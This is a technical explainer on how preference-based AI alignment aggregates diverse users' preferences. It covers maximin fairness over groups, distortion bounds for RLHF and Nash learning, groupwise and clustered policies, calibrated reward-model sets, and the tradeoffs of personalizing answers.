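| Groups the developer uses | Policy | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C separately | always d | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A and B merged, C separate | always d | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B and C merged, A separate | a 36%, b 64% | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
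| A and C merged, B separate | a 56%, b 44% | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Everyone merged | always a | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

When B and C are merged, group C loses nearly all its utility, yet the developer's measure improves because the worst-off group now appears to get 0.42 instead of 0.40. In general, a merged group's average is never lower than the utility of its worst-off part, so using coarser groups can raise the maximin score but never lower it. With a single group, maximin is the same as the utilitarian sum.

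The result also depends on how the developer defines the merged group's utility. A reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons of B and C would rank the trial slightly above b, although b has the higher average utility.

Splitting groups further protects small groups that really differ, but it leaves less data for each group, so an estimation error can decide which one maximin favours. Criteria that count individual users, such as the core, don't require the developer to draw group boundaries, but they require each user's utilities, which are even harder to learn than a group's. Developers who use maximin can at least repeat the calculation with different groupings and check whether the policy changes, as it does here.

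## How much is lost by insisting on one policy?

A developer who trains a single policy doesn't have to decide where one group ends and the next begins, but users can lose in two ways. The first is an *information loss*, which happens because comparisons don't show how strongly people feel. A policy trained on them may therefore not be the best single policy even on average, though better data can reduce this loss. The second is a *sharing loss*, which happens because opposed groups can't all be satisfied with the same answers, even by a developer who knows everyone's utilities. Only giving different users different answers can reduce it.

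In the example of the 13-year-old's social media account, separate policies would give every group its favourite answer, worth 1. The single policy with the highest average utility always gives either the flat no (a), which averages 0.47, or the trial (d), which is worth x, whichever is higher. Training on error-free comparisons leads to d at every x, even when x is below 0.47.

| x | Separate policies | Best single policy | Policy trained on comparisons | Sharing loss | Information loss |
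|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |

At x = 0.3, sharing one policy lowers the average about three times as much as missing information does. Treating the groups fairly within a single policy lowers it less than either, because the policy with the highest Nash welfare averages 0.40, which is 0.07 below the best single policy.

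### How much can comparisons hide?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the information loss with *distortion*, a concept from voting theory. They divide the highest average utility that any single policy could achieve by the average utility of the trained policy, and take the worst case over all populations. A method with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half the average utility of the best single policy. In the example at x = 0.3, the ratio is 0.47/0.30, or about 1.6.

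They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user follows a personal Bradley-Terry model,

P(y over z) = σ(η × (u(y) − u(z))),

where σ is the logistic function and η measures how sharply users choose. If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

η / (4σ(η) − 2),

which is about η/2 when η is large. RLHF without a KL penalty follows the Borda rule, and its distortion is at most the square of this number. For large η, it lies between about η and a multiple of η². Nash learning, which then produces a maximal lottery, achieves the lowest possible distortion.

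| η | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The worst case for every method is a population in which a minority cares intensely about one answer. Suppose η is 10 and 31.6 percent of users value one answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values that answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. All comparisons then split 50 to 50, because the majority's preferences are so weak that these users often choose against them. The minority's favourite has an average utility of 0.316 and every other answer only 0.068, but no method can identify the favourite from the comparisons. When there are many answers, any method will usually pick one of the others and lose a factor of about 4.6 in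 average utility.

Nash learning does no worse than this bound because its policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. The logistic curve flattens as differences grow, so for any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(η × (u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ η × u/4 − (σ(η) − 1/2) × v.

Let u be a user's utility from an answer drawn from the Nash policy, and v the utility from an answer drawn from the best single policy. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the user prefers the first answer with probability σ(η(u − v)), where σ is the logistic function. Then σ(η(u − v)) − 1/2 is at most ηu/4 − (σ(η) − 1/2)v. Averaged over users and answers, the left side is at least zero, because the Nash policy is preferred at least half the time against any other policy. If the two policies have average utilities W and W*, then ηW/4 is at least (σ(η) − 1/2)W*, so W*/W is at most η/(4σ(η) − 2).

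Users who choose less consistently reveal more about how strongly they feel, because they make mistakes more often when two answers are close in value. In the example at x = 0.3, both the Borda rule and the maximal lottery select the flat no, the best answer on average, when η is 5, but they select the trial when η is 10.

This works only if users' errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the same η for everyone. Otherwise, users who choose carefully would appear to have strong preferences. Distortion measures only average utility, so a policy with a distortion of 1 can still give a group no utility.

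Developers can avoid the lower bound by collecting more data from each user. When each user makes two or more comparisons, Gölz and colleagues prove the bound only for methods that rarely choose an answer that would lose a majority vote against every other answer. A method that considered how one person's choices relate to each other might do better. Halpern and colleagues add that the time people take to choose also gives information about how strongly they feel.

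### Is RLHF a bad utilitarian?

RLHF can do much worse when a KL limit keeps the policy close to the starting model. Suppose η is 10 and there are three answers, P, Q and R. Ninety-nine percent of users value P at 0.1, Q at 0 and R at 1, and the remaining 1 percent value only Q, at 1. Labellers see R a hundred times as often as P or Q. R wins nearly always, but Q beats R in 1 percent of their comparisons and P beats R in 0.5 percent, so the reward model scores Q above P. If the starting model almost never gives R and the KL limit stops training from changing that, the policy shifts from P to Q. The average utility of Q is 0.01, about a tenth of P's.

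Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η. If developers don't choose the two answers in each comparison independently, the distortion can be arbitrarily large even at a fixed η. In both cases, the bound for Nash learning holds relative to the best policy within the same KL limit.

Haghtalab also co-wrote a more favourable analysis, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026). It covers RLHF with *reward clipping*, which cuts off extreme scores before policy training. In a representative case, distortion grows roughly as η × B, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between how often an answer appears in the comparisons and how often the starting model gives it. A hundredfold mismatch gives B = 4.6, and a ten-thousandfold mismatch only doubles that. If the answers in the comparisons come from the starting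 model, distortion is at most a constant times η, which is the best possible rate.

The two papers are compatible, because the exponential loss requires an extreme mismatch and Gölz and colleagues left the matched case open. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes in its lay summary that RLHF does not usually break down just because users have diverse preferences. For average utility, this seems right as long as developers collect comparisons of their own model's answers. It is less reassuring for those who reuse comparisons of other models' answers or deliberately pair contrasting answers to bring out disagreement, as in the Community Alignment dataset.

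### One model, different answers

Distortion compares a policy with the best single policy, so even a policy with a distortion of 1 still has the full sharing loss. Developers may be able to reduce that loss with one model, which can give different people different answers if it has information about them, such as saved instructions or earlier conversations.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a single policy that takes a user's group memberships into account. If the groups don't overlap, developers can run Nash learning on each one. But a user may be over 60, a parent and a coffee expert at once, and can receive only one answer. Training a separate policy for every combination of K groups would mean up to 2^K policies, or 1,024 for ten groups, many with hardly any data.

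Their algorithm, *Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback* (GLHF), keeps a lottery over answers and a weight for each group. It gives each user a weighted mixture of their groups' lotteries. After the user compares two answers, it moves those lotteries towards the chosen answer and away from the other. It also raises the weight of any group whose lottery did better than the mixture. The final policy is an average over all rounds.

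GLHF's guarantee covers all groups at once. For any fixed lottery within the KL limit, consider the probability that a member of group k prefers its answer to the policy's, minus the probability of the reverse. With m answers, T users and K groups, this margin is at most roughly a constant times

√[(m − 1) × (1 + τ + log(K/δ)) / (T × p_k)],

where p_k is the group's share, τ the KL limit and δ the probability that the guarantee fails. This version applies when the algorithm chooses which answers to compare. Because K appears only inside a logarithm, adding groups costs little. Small groups are more expensive, and a group with 1 percent of users needs fifty times as many users in total as a group with half of them.

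As the data grow, each group's distortion falls to at most η/(4σ(η) − 2), now measured against the best fixed lottery for that group. If a group's members share a favourite answer that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1. In the example, all three groups would get close to a utility of 1. This guarantee is stronger than minimizing the largest training loss of any group, which is the aim of an earlier method, Group Robust Preference Optimization. Brodkey and colleagues point out that a group whose loss is not the largest can still be far from its own best result.

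The developer has to name the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to during both training and use. When members of a group have conflicting preferences, a policy can also satisfy the group's guarantee while serving some of them badly. If the developer treated groups B and C as one group at x = 0.3, a policy that always gave them b would satisfy the guarantee, although b is worthless to C.

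Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups based on age, expertise, having children and other traits. They also had a language model rate six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas. In both tests they treated the ratings as utilities and gave the algorithm one simulated comparison per person. The table shows the distortion of the worst-served group, averaged over many runs.

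| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Picking at random | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, picking at random served the worst-off group better than either method that learned a single lottery for everyone. Those methods raised average utility but made several groups worse off. GLHF's advantage over random picking was small, and the researchers had chosen some groups because their preferences differed from the average. The larger gains in the other test came from people simulated by language models, which can exaggerate differences between groups. The experiments show that GLHF can work but provide little evidence about how much a typical chatbot user would gain.

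### A few policies for many robots

Developers can also train several policies and assign each user to one of them. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with a single policy for everyone and with a separate policy for each user. Thirty simulated users judged short clips of four simulated walking robots as good or bad, and each user judged only 50 or 100 clips per robot. The users differed in how much they valued three traits, such as energy efficiency, stability and a regular gait.

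The PREC method first learns a common description of the robots' movements from all users' clips, without using their judgments. It then sorts users into two, three or five groups with a form of expectation-maximization and trains a policy for each group. When it learns a group's reward, it gives the judgments of users outside the group a weight of 0.05, so that a small group's reward doesn't depend entirely on a few labels.

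When users made no mistakes, three or five policies did better than one or thirty on all four robots, as measured by average utility, average utility among the worst-off 30 percent of users, and Nash welfare. The pattern mostly held after the researchers altered 16 or 28 percent of the judgments. A single policy had to learn from contradictory judgments, while a policy for one user had at most 100 to learn from. With three equal groups, each policy could learn from the judgments of ten users.

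Grouping explains only part of this success. On Walker2d, one of the robots, the average utility of the worst-off 30 percent was 0.481 with the full method. With the same number of policies, but without the common description and the small weight for other users' judgments, it fell to 0.188. On HalfCheetah, the same change lowered the figure only from 0.574 to 0.555.

These users were scripts, and a separate test suggests that such users formed fairly distinct clusters. With five groups, PREC's clusters had a *silhouette score* of 0.54 on the users' true preferences, on a scale from −1 to 1 where a high score means that users are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. Real people's preferences for chatbot answers seem to cluster much less, so a few policies may capture less of what they want. The advantage of a few shared policies over individual ones should also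 shrink as each user supplies more data.

### Sets of reward models

Developers who cannot identify groups can still avoid reducing everyone's preferences to one score. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues describe a method from the 2025 paper *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, which learns a small set of reward models. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every two answers, the fraction of reward models that score y above z equals the fraction of people who prefer y to z. If reward model k has weight λ_k, this means

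sum of λ_k over all k with r_k(y) > r_k(z) = P(y over z).

In the example, three reward models are calibrated if they have the rankings of groups A, B and C and weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. Together they represent the cycle between a, b and c, which no single reward model can. The method doesn't require annotators' identities or predefined groups.

However, calibration does not reveal the real groups. The alternative population of parents that produces the same comparisons gives another calibrated set, in which no model ranks b first. A calibrated set therefore preserves how much people disagree on each pair of answers, but not necessarily the combinations of views they hold.

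The developer also has to decide how to use the set. Halpern and colleagues list several options: show the user several answers side by side, combine them into a consensus statement, choose the policy that best matches the user's stated preference, or pick one at random. Picking at random still gives every user the same lottery. Showing several answers or matching the user's stated preference can reduce the loss from sharing one policy, because parents who want a firm recommendation can get one while others get a list of questions.

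### When is one policy unavoidable?

Some outputs have to be the same for everyone they affect. A group that asks an AI system to draft a joint statement needs one text, and a robot in a shared home can move in only one way at a time. When a government system applies a public rule, such as who qualifies for a benefit, two people in the same situation should get the same decision, whatever rule they would prefer.

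Sometimes the system has no information about who is asking. If a parent without an account types only the question about the daughter, the model receives the same input whichever of the three groups the parent belongs to. It therefore has to use the same lottery for all of them, even if it could tailor its answers to users it can identify. Fairness criteria for a single policy then still apply, but only among users the model can't distinguish.

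In most other chatbot conversations, the developer does not have to use a single policy. The developer can let users save their preferences, or have the model ask the parent whether she wants advice or questions to think about. Asking takes a little of her time, but the model then doesn't have to guess her group from her past behaviour.

### The case against splitting

The simplest objection to separate policies is that each learns from less data, so errors are largest for small groups. Methods that share what groups have in common only partly solve this.

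Developers may also assign users to the wrong group. In the example, a correctly placed user gets 1 under separate policies, while a misplaced one gets 0.05 on average if mistakes are spread evenly over the other two groups. If e is the fraction of users misplaced, the average utility is

1 − 0.95 × e.

With 16 percent of users misplaced, this is 0.85. At x = 0.3, separate policies are still far better than any single policy. At x = 0.9, users are better off on average with the shared policy, and separate policies are better only if developers misplace fewer than about 10.5 percent of users. When a good compromise exists, splitting users between policies therefore offers little benefit and depends on accurate group labels.

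More policies also take more work to check for safety. Kim, Lee and colleagues give the example of medical exoskeletons, powered frames that help people walk. US regulations for these devices require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, which would be very hard to repeat for every user's policy. This is a strong reason to prefer a few policies when mistakes can injure people, though it matters less for the tone of a chatbot's replies.

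Another worry, raised by Halpern and colleagues, is that personalization can narrow the information people receive and reinforce their existing views. They note calls to limit it. In the example, permissive parents would get permission and might never read about the risks. The calculation above counts this as a complete success because it measures only whether parents get the answer they like. If an unwelcome consideration would have led some parents to a better decision, their utilities leave out part of what matters.

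A single policy does not guarantee variety either. If it always recommends the trial, no parent sees the arguments for a flat no or for full privacy, and strong optimization tends to concentrate a shared policy on a few answers. The worry about narrowness is therefore a better reason to include opposing considerations in each answer than to give everyone the same one. A model could give a firm yes to a parent who wants one and still mention the main risks, although parents who want only the verdict may like that answer a little less.
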